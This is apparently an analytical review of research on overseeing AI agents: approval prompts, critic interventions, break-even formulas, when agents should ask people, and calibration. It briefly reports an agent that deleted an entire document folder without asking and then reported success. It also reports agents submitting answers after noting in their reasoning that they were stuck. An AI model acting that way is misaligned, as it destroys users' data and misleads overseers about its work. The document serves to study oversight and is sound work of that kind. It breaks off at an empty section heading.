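According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This could mean that people review plans more carefully than commands, since they see far fewer plans and a plan describes what the agent intends in ordinary language. If so, it would make sense to do more of the review at the planning stage, before the agent has done any work.

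But the two rates don't establish this. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate can be correct. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Plans also give users more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, just as people using Magentic-UI often edited plans to add their own preferences. Users may also ask for plans mainly when the task is difficult, or those who ask may be more careful to begin with. A fair comparison would require planting known faults in plans, as the vendor did in the prompts, and counting how many users noticed.

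*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, which leaves even attentive users with no prompt to refuse.

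### Errors that appear after the plan

Reviewing an agent's plan can't catch errors the agent makes while carrying it out, such as the single-fly shortcut that Passi and Singh describe. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks.

Another of the laboratory's tasks was to work out from video when a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. Software tracks the tip of the leg in every frame. The agent calculates the tip's speed, smooths out the noise and labels the leg as moving when the speed passes a cutoff. It must do this only for the periods when the fly is walking, which are listed in a separate file.

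The lead researcher described how an agent could follow this plan and still get every label wrong. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs without an error and the graph looks plausible.

More detailed instructions might prevent some of these errors, but the laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, which made its assumptions easier to see. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper code, and one researcher worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run. Supplying the solution would be fine outside a test, but a user who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating.

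The lead researcher also had a check that did not depend on the agent's account of its work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted their positions and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. If the lines moved any other way, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Someone who knows how flies walk can read the plot at a glance, but it would not reveal a one-frame shift, because the lines would still alternate. Passi and Singh don't measure how many errors the check catches.

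## When does an intervention help, and when does it do harm?

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Whether intervening helps on average depends on how often each happens.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent left alone succeeds in a share p of its runs. An overseer, either a person or a program, steps in on a share t of the runs that would have failed and a share f of those that would have succeeded. Stepping in turns a share r of those failing runs into successes (the recovery rate) and a share d of those succeeding runs into failures (the disruption rate). The success rate then changes by

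(1 − p) · t · r − p · f · d

The first term is the runs gained and the second is the runs lost. For example, an overseer might step in on 80% of failing runs and 20% of good ones, with a recovery rate of 15% and a disruption rate of 40%. If the agent alone succeeds 70% of the time, the overseer gains 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 3.6 percentage points and loses 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 5.6, which lowers the success rate by 2 points. If the agent alone succeeds only 30% of the time, the same overseer gains 8.4 points and loses 2.4, which raises the success rate by 6 points. The gains and losses are equal when the agent alone succeeds t·r / (t·r + f·d) = 60% of the time.

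Better detection of failing runs has limited benefit. An overseer that intervened in every failing run and no others would raise a 70% success rate by only 4.5 percentage points, because 85% of those runs would still fail.

A small net change can also hide many changes in both directions. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), written guidance for a web agent changed the outcome of 34 of 165 tasks. Twenty went from failure to success and 14 from success to failure, for a net gain of six. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports that gains and losses also partly cancelled out for coding agents that received advice while they worked.

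### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an automatic critic intervenes. The critic was a small language model they had trained to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it rated a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful run 94% of the time.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The warning told the agent that its action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider, but not what was wrong. The critic could step in up to three times per run.

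The researchers used three sets of tasks: HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; the GAIA questions; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence. The last column shows the range across these four versions.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success alone | Change with the critic (points) |
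|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | -7.3 to -2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | -3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | -29.3 to -25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | -10.0 to -4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | -11.1 to -3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | -34.5 to -30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | -1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | -0.8 to +0.5 |

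The MiniMax agent's drop in performance is far too large to be chance. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Most of the other changes are close to or below the smallest change the study could reliably detect, about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. The best-supported finding is therefore that the same critic can have little effect on one agent and severely harm another.

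The GAIA results also show that a high failure rate is not enough to make intervention worthwhile. The Qwen agent failed 81% of those tasks without the critic, and adding the critic didn't improve its results.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that gains from such critics are limited to about 1 to 3 points, roughly what they saw on ALFWorld. On HotPotQA, they estimated that a critic that stepped in only on runs that would have failed would gain 4 to 8 points. Always picking the better of two full attempts by the agent would have gained 7 to 11 points.

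Some of the recoveries and disruptions attributed to the critic are probably ordinary variation between runs. The Qwen agent was right 57% of the time with one attempt and 68% with the better of two. This implies that a plain second try would turn about a quarter of its failures into successes and about a fifth of its successes into failures. In one set of 100 questions, the critic's interventions turned 7 of 42 failures into successes (17%) and 11 of 58 successes into failures (19%). Chance affects the net change in success less, because it moves runs in both directions.

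The paper's totals for r and d are also hard to use because they don't match its main results. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for the GLM agent on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would be a clear gain, but the main results show no gain for this agent on either benchmark.

### Interrupting too early

Vasudev and colleagues trace all the losses on HotPotQA to runs in which the agent alone would have given the right answer within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at once and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

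Another experiment compared rules for when to step in. The Qwen agent succeeded on 57% of HotPotQA tasks when left alone, 51% when the critic intervened, and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random steps. Because an accurate critic did hardly better than random timing, most of the damage came from interrupting at all. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave a success rate of 53%.

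Vasudev and colleagues recommend leaving the agent alone for at least its first two steps. Waiting longer seems to suit tasks that the agent often gets right immediately, but it doesn't help everywhere. On ALFWorld, where the Qwen agent rarely succeeded, undoing actions only late in the run lowered its success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%.

### Trying it on a small sample first

Vasudev and colleagues advise running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a critic before deploying it, to estimate r and d. They count both rates over all runs, including those where the critic does not intervene, so the formula no longer includes t and f. Intervention should help if the agent's failure rate is above d / (r + d), though they would want some margin above that threshold.

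The pilot ran the Qwen agent on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. Because the agent failed more often than that, the pilot predicted a gain, and the full set of 202 tasks showed a small one. But an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six tasks out of 50, so each pass gives very little data on d. A pilot of this size would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it is too small to distinguish a two-point gain from a two-point loss.

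### Errors that agents fix by themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. Two language models proposed where the errors were, and three researchers checked every label. The team found 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 (52%) without outside help.

In desktop tasks, half of the agents' recoveries from errors took no more than two steps, but the slowest took 78. In web tasks, half took no more than three steps, and the slowest took 48. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it but sometimes took much longer to correct it.

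Agents fixed 55% of their errors in the desktop tasks and 33% in the web tasks. The web agent used a different model (GPT-5) and a different way of operating the browser, so the web tasks themselves may explain little of the gap. Three models attempted the desktop tasks. The newer Claude model fixed more of its errors than the older one, and it still led by about 20 percentage points on shared tasks.

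Duan and colleagues then tried to predict from the task and up to five recent steps, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would fix it. The fourth column, calculated from the published results, shows the accuracy of always guessing that the agent will recover.

| Agent's model | Errors fixed without help | Correct predictions | Correct if always guessing recovery | Lasting errors identified |
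|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 74% | 56% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 77% | 63% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 77% | 67% | 59% |

The predictions are better than guessing, but they miss between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that last. They also start from a known error, which a real overseer would first have to notice.

Waiting a couple of steps is a simpler way to separate lasting errors from those the agent will fix itself. In the desktop tasks, agents never fixed 45% of their errors. At least half of the recoveries happened within two steps, so lasting errors made up at least 62% of those still unfixed at that point. An overseer who waited that long would intervene less often on errors the agent was about to fix.

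Agents can still fail a task after fixing an error. They completed 60% of the runs in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed only some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none. These figures don't show how much fixing errors contributed, because easier tasks may produce both easier errors and more completed runs.

Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any of these runs, so they can't say whether intervening would have worked better than waiting. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* by continuing ALFWorld runs from the same point with and without an intervention. The intervention had the agent look at its surroundings again. In some runs, they had first shown the agent an observation that was two actions out of date.

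Over 106 tasks, when the agent had outdated information, having it look again immediately turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When its information was correct, looking again fixed 2 runs and made 6 fail. Even a seemingly harmless reminder of what an agent already knows can make it go wrong.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a rule to step in only when the agent had probably received a faulty observation and looking again was likely to help. Over 300 new runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. A rule that stepped in about as often, but based only on signs of a faulty observation, raised the success rate by 2 percentage points. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

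### When people step in, and when language models do

People seem to wait longer than language models before intervening. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people and language models act as teachers who watched a student reason through brain teasers. The teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. Language models interrupted on 94% of attempts, on average after seeing about a quarter of the reasoning. The 25 people in the same condition interrupted on 74%, after seeing about three quarters of the reasoning.

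On puzzles the student would have solved alone, the models interrupted 72% of the time and the people 37%. These percentages correspond to f in the break-even formula, so on this evidence people interrupt needlessly less often than the models do, though the data cover only six puzzles.

The student was a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the study is somewhat more relevant to agents than its classroom setting suggests. But the student only wrote out its reasoning about riddles and used no tools, so waiting to correct it did no harm. An agent's mistake can change a file or submit a form. The researchers also faulted the models for giving away solutions, which matters in teaching but not when someone just wants an agent to buy museum tickets. The study therefore supports a difference in habits between people and models, but it doesn't show how long to wait before correcting an agent at work.

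### Knowledge the agent lacks

Vasudev and colleagues tested only interventions from automatic critics, not people, and their standard warning gave the agent no new facts. A user who types "the weeks in this calendar start on Monday" gives the agent a fact it can use, so the recovery rate may be much higher. The disruption rate may also be lower, because a specific remark gives the agent less reason to doubt the rest of its work.

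Adding detail to a warning isn't enough to make it help. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write a tailored warning, the Qwen agent did better than with the standard one (54% against 50%) but still worse than it did alone, and the MiniMax agent fell from 37% to 25%. The tailored warnings were longer, but the model that wrote them had no more information than the agent.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) got larger gains with advice from a stronger model in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. They used fixed rules to detect signs of trouble in a coding agent's work, such as repeating an action or submitting a change without testing it. When a rule is triggered, the stronger model suggests a next step. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs.

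| Help for the agent | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| A new plan, based on an earlier attempt | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| A standard message when a rule fires | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Specific advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Specific advice when a rule fires | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

Specific advice at the right moment added 5 to 15 points, well above the ceiling that Vasudev and colleagues describe. On an easier set of repairs, it added 5 points for an agent that already succeeded 74% of the time. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains of up to 14% from small overseers that predict whether intervening will help and then give instructions. The low ceiling therefore seems to apply to vague warnings rather than to intervention in general.

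Knowledgeable advisers can still do harm. Liu and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent received a new plan to edit a file that did not exist. It spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never repaired the fault, though it had done so without the plan. In another failure, an adviser that checked every five steps told the agent to keep searching just after it had found the faulty code. By the time the adviser suggested a repair, the agent had decided to stop.

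People often have knowledge that no adviser model could supply. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users sometimes realized only while watching the agent that they had left out a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy. The agent can't correct a wrong choice of brand by itself, because nothing on the page shows which one the user wants.

Participants in *Atria Dawn* (2026) recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks they had done with agents. They said that human help had resolved 76% of these difficulties and the agent had resolved 23%. The help was mostly information or a diagnosis, and people took over the work in fewer than 1% of cases. These figures rely on memory and cover only the worst difficulty in each task, so they leave out the small errors that agents fix unnoticed. Nobody knows how many of the difficulties the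 agents would have overcome without help.

Applying the formula to invented numbers shows how much such knowledge could matter. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the person overseeing it notices only half of the failing runs and needlessly interrupts a fifth of the good ones. With a recovery rate of 60% and a disruption rate of 10%, the interventions add 9 points to the success rate and take away 1.4. A person who misses many errors can therefore still be useful, provided that their corrections work.

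### Actions that nobody can undo

Waiting to see whether the agent recovers makes sense only while recovery is possible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that an agent can fully reverse, such as ticking a box on an unsent form, from those it can only compensate for, such as sending a mistaken message, which it can follow with a cancellation. It counts completing a payment as irreversible, so in the ticket run an overseer can safely leave the agent to correct itself only until it pays.

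The break-even formula treats all failures alike, so it is of little use in such cases, where the size of the loss matters. If the agent picks the wrong day for $40 tickets one time in fifty, and the user catches half of these mistakes at the payment prompt, the prompt saves 40 cents per purchase on average. That may just about justify a few seconds of attention. At the same rates, the prompt would save $40 on a $4,000 transfer. It also carries little risk of disruption, because clicking "allow" leaves the run unchanged.

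Agents can't be relied on to pause by themselves. In a test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions changed from copying a single file to deleting everything in a folder of documents. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking and reported success.

It can be hard to say which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nothing can fully undo a message once people have read it. Restoring an earlier version of a file can also erase a colleague's later additions.

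Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects may be permanent. They then used recorded runs to test a gate that would ask a person before any action not known to be harmless or exactly restorable. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is tolerable for someone who runs a few tasks a day, but someone who runs dozens would get many more prompts, and people refuse fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grows. A gate that asks less often would need a reliable list of which actions have permanent effects. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, he agreed with the original class for 75 and judged 67 to be harder to undo.

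## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

An agent can show approval prompts that developers build in, and it can also decide on its own to stop and ask a question, such as whether the user wants a morning or an afternoon slot. It will sometimes guess wrong if it asks too rarely, but asking too often leaves the user with as much work as doing the task alone.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

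Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that Digital Watch summarized, covers Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

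The two increases are compatible. A user who must approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, interrupting is the main way to correct the agent while it works.

Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but acknowledges that these users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so new users had to change a setting to work without it. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day and was probably unlike the typical new user from the start.

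On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of the interruptions by people, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent might have obtained some of that information by asking.

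*SWE-chat* (2026), a newer collection of real coding sessions, suggests that agents ask much less often. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, more often by correcting finished work than by interrupting. The 3% figure is lower than even the rate at which Anthropic's newest users interrupted, so the two sources are hard to reconcile. They may count questions differently or cover different kinds of users. Not all pushback means that the agent should have asked, since users also change their minds, but it was about fifteen times as common as questions.

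### Weighing an answer against an interruption

Decision theory has a standard rule for when to seek information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to agents. For each possible question, the agent estimates

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

It asks the question with the highest net value, or goes ahead without asking if no question has a net value above zero.

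Suppose the two museum tickets cost $40 together and the museum gives no refunds. The agent estimates from the user's calendar that there is a 70% chance the morning suits them and a 30% chance that only the afternoon does. If it buys morning tickets without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × $40 = $12. If it asks first, it buys the right tickets, so the answer is worth $12. If the interruption takes time and attention that the user values at $2, the net value of asking is $10 and the agent should ask.

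The value of asking depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. If the agent were 97% sure the user would pick the morning, the answer would be worth only $1.20, less than the cost of the interruption. If the museum exchanged tickets for a $3 fee, the answer would be worth 90 cents, even with the original 30% chance of a mistake. If both slots suited the user equally well, the answer would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was of the user's choice.

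*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents do better when they estimate the value of each question than when they keep asking until their uncertainty falls below a fixed level, a common approach that ignores what the answers are worth. In a test on planning household tasks, agents that estimated this value satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

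### Searching before asking

An agent can sometimes find a missing fact without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyzes how long it should keep looking. In the paper's main example, a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The records of earlier orders may or may not contain the answer.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let p be the chance that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

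q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 30% at the start to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five.

For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds, both based on the number of failed searches. One determines when the agent sends its question. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits for a reply, since it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

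q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. In the paper's worked example, c = 0.1, η = w = 1 and a = 0.5, so the part in brackets is 3. Searching is therefore worthwhile while q(k) is above 3.3%, and a waiting agent stops searching after five failures.

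When the agent should send its question depends on how much the notification itself disturbs the person. If the penalty for that disturbance is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 3, it should search once before asking, and if the penalty is 8, it should search three times.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, yet asking early is still the best policy. So an agent that asks few questions may not be using the person's time well.

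### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents share one person, each answer delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang show that this can change which question the person should answer first. In their example, the person can answer one question per period:

- **Task A** is the most urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact.
- **Task B** is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance.
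- **Task C** is the least urgent, and only the person knows the answer.

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. When C is also waiting, the person should start with B, which lowers the expected total cost from 7.65 to 7.36. The agent working on A will probably find the answer itself while the person answers B, which leaves the person free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the right order.

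The researchers calculate a penalty for each pair of tasks that share a person. The penalty is how much greater the pair's total loss is with one person between them than with a person each. Suppose neither agent can find the answer itself or do other work while it waits, each period of delay adds 4 to the loss for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2. A central program adds up these penalties when it decides which agents should search, work or ask.

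In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost an average of only 0.07% more than the best possible policy. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions, since a version that did this but ignored the queue for the person's attention cost only 1.1% more on average. Accounting for the queue mattered more with more agents, and it saved 12.1% with 48 tasks.

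In another test, language models carried out purchasing tasks and could ask a scripted person who always gave the right answer. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, pricing their attention saved 11.2% on average compared with ignoring the queue. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, so the average is imprecise. Pricing saved nothing when searches were expensive but the person was always available. Such a system might help someone who occasionally checks on dozens of agents, but someone who sits next to a few probably doesn't need it.

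In the model, agents never act on a guess. Real agents often do, so the savings depend on agents stopping when they should.

### Scoring an agent's questions

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when guessing won't work. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps made by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one database task is to count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, a Llama model that has the missing information. If a question targets a gap, the model gives the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

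The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a gap) and recall (the share of the gaps that its questions resolve).

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them each resolve a different gap, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, and resolves a gap with it, has 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent could score 80% by asking five questions and resolving four gaps.

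The table shows the results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
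| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

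Every model did far worse when it had to ask, partly because of its judgment about when to ask and partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in only 13% of attempts. With three independent attempts, it has a 34% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to what Gemini and Claude achieved on the database tasks.

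A higher Ask-F1 also doesn't always mean more success. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate. Its many irrelevant questions lowered its precision but didn't make the tasks fail. Precision is meant to capture the time such questions would take from a real person.

Asking everything at the start would not have worked, because most gaps become visible only during the task. Claude's recall was 11% when it saw only the description of a database task and 61% when it could explore the database.

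Models that noticed a gap didn't always stop to ask. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly carried on confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

Training can improve this judgment. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Its precision and recall improved, and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks, and the simulated person was the same kind of judge that gave the rewards, so it is unclear how well the gains would carry over to real users.

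### How few requests can be enough

An agent can get most of the benefit of constant help from a few well-timed requests. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object from an ambiguous hint. When the agent requested help, a better-trained model, not a person, chose its next action. The table shows the results for the harder of two kinds of task.

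| When the agent got help | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30.0% |
| At random steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| When a step seemed difficult enough | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| When a trained helper requested it | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With one request per task, the trained helper scored within 5 points of what help at every step achieved. It beat random timing by six tasks, but the exact size of that lead is uncertain because there were only 40 test tasks.

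Asking for help whenever a step seemed difficult did no better than asking at random. One action by the stronger model would make the situation easier, so the agent would take over again, get stuck and ask for help again. The trained helper avoided this by requesting help only if the extra chance of success justified the expected number of extra requests, including later ones. The researchers kept the number of requests within a limit by adjusting the penalty for each one.

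In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026), ten people with Minecraft experience advised an agent that was trying to make objects in the game. The agent asked for help only after it had failed more than a set number of times in a row.

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10% on the harder of the two test tasks, making a stone pickaxe. Above 3, the success rate fell sharply because the agent often got into situations it couldn't escape. On the easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a threshold of 5. The best threshold therefore depends on the task, and 3 is unlikely to be right for every agent.

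The way the agent asked for help also affected the results. Across the study's hard tasks, experts who received only a log of the agent's actions spent an average of 310 seconds helping, and the agent succeeded 68% of the time. When a language model asked the experts specific questions and turned their answers into a plan, they spent an average of 79 seconds and the agent succeeded 82% of the time.

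### Agents that are confident and wrong

Rules that weigh the value of an answer need a calibrated estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. A calibrated agent that is 80% confident, for example, is right about 80% of the time. In the ticket run, the agent might be 99% sure that the last column of the calendar is Saturday when it is actually Sunday. Under the decision rule, checking would then be worth 1% of $40, or 40 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of an interruption. The agent would buy tickets for the wrong day even though it followed the rule correctly.

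Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes this problem for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model. Ignoring the cost of finishing the work itself, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below

q − γ/L

where q is the stronger model's success rate, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. With q = 95%, γ = $2 and L = $40, the threshold is 90%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time but estimates 95% will keep working when it should hand over. Shaikh proves, under simplifying assumptions, that poor calibration limits how well any such rule can do, and argues that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. The only test with real language models used one pair of small coding models.

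There is some evidence that an agent's uncertainty is a useful signal. Agents ask more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign of calibration, though it warns that they may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty from a model's internal activity rather than from what it wrote. It compared the activity during a task with activity from past successes and failures, and handed the task to Claude Opus 5 when the activity looked more like that of a failure. On computer tasks, this raised success by 6.55 to 11.94 points compared with handing over the same share of tasks at random.

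That result doesn't require calibrated estimates. *LEASH* hands over the tasks that look riskiest, up to a chosen share, so it only has to rank them in roughly the right order. That is enough for someone who can help with a fixed share of tasks, but deciding whether a particular question is worth $2 of a user's time requires a calibrated probability. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for their strongest models.

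The evidence against relying on agents' own judgment is at least as strong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions the more effort they put into reasoning, and didn't adapt their questions to the situation. The GPT models' low recall in HiL-Bench also fits overconfidence, since an agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to ask about it. *LEASH* uses internal activity partly because models' stated confidence is often unreliable.

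An agent that counts its failures, as the Minecraft agent did, doesn't need to estimate its confidence, but it can count only the failures it detects. Clicking on Sunday produces no error message, so the count would stay at zero.

Fixed checkpoints make an agent stop whether or not it detects a problem. The approval prompt at the payment in the ticket run is one example. Many developers seem to prefer such checkpoints. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones, while only 2 wanted them just when something risky or unexpected happened.

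## Why is a better result after an edit not proof that the edit worked?

Suppose the agent buys museum tickets for Sunday and the museum refunds them. The user restores the run to the moment before the agent opened the calendar, adds the line "the weeks in this calendar start on Monday" to the plan, and lets the agent continue. This time it buys tickets for Saturday. The added line may have fixed the problem, but at least seven other explanations fit the same two results.

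### Success on a second try

The agent might have picked Saturday on a second try without any help. The more often the agent would succeed unaided, the weaker one success is as evidence that the edit worked. Suppose the user thinks the edit has a 50% chance of being useful, and a useful edit would make the agent succeed in 80% of replays. If the agent would succeed unaided in 30% of replays, one success raises the chance that the edit was useful to 73%. If it would succeed unaided in 70%, the chance rises only to 53%.

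People also choose to edit the runs that failed, so regression to the mean can make a useless edit look effective. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. About 30 first attempts fail, and the user adds a useless remark to each of those and tries again. About 21 of the 30 now succeed, so the remark appears to have fixed most of the failures. If the user also reran the 70 successes, about 21 of them would fail, but people rarely rerun successes.

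The effect is usually smaller than in this example, because a failure also suggests that the task is hard. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic debugging, reran the tasks from 57 failed runs with no edit, because the published logs did not contain enough of the state to replay them. Five of the new runs succeeded, though the model version may have differed. The share was higher, about a quarter, for the Qwen agent on HotPotQA.

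### A fresh start, an ignored edit or a changed website

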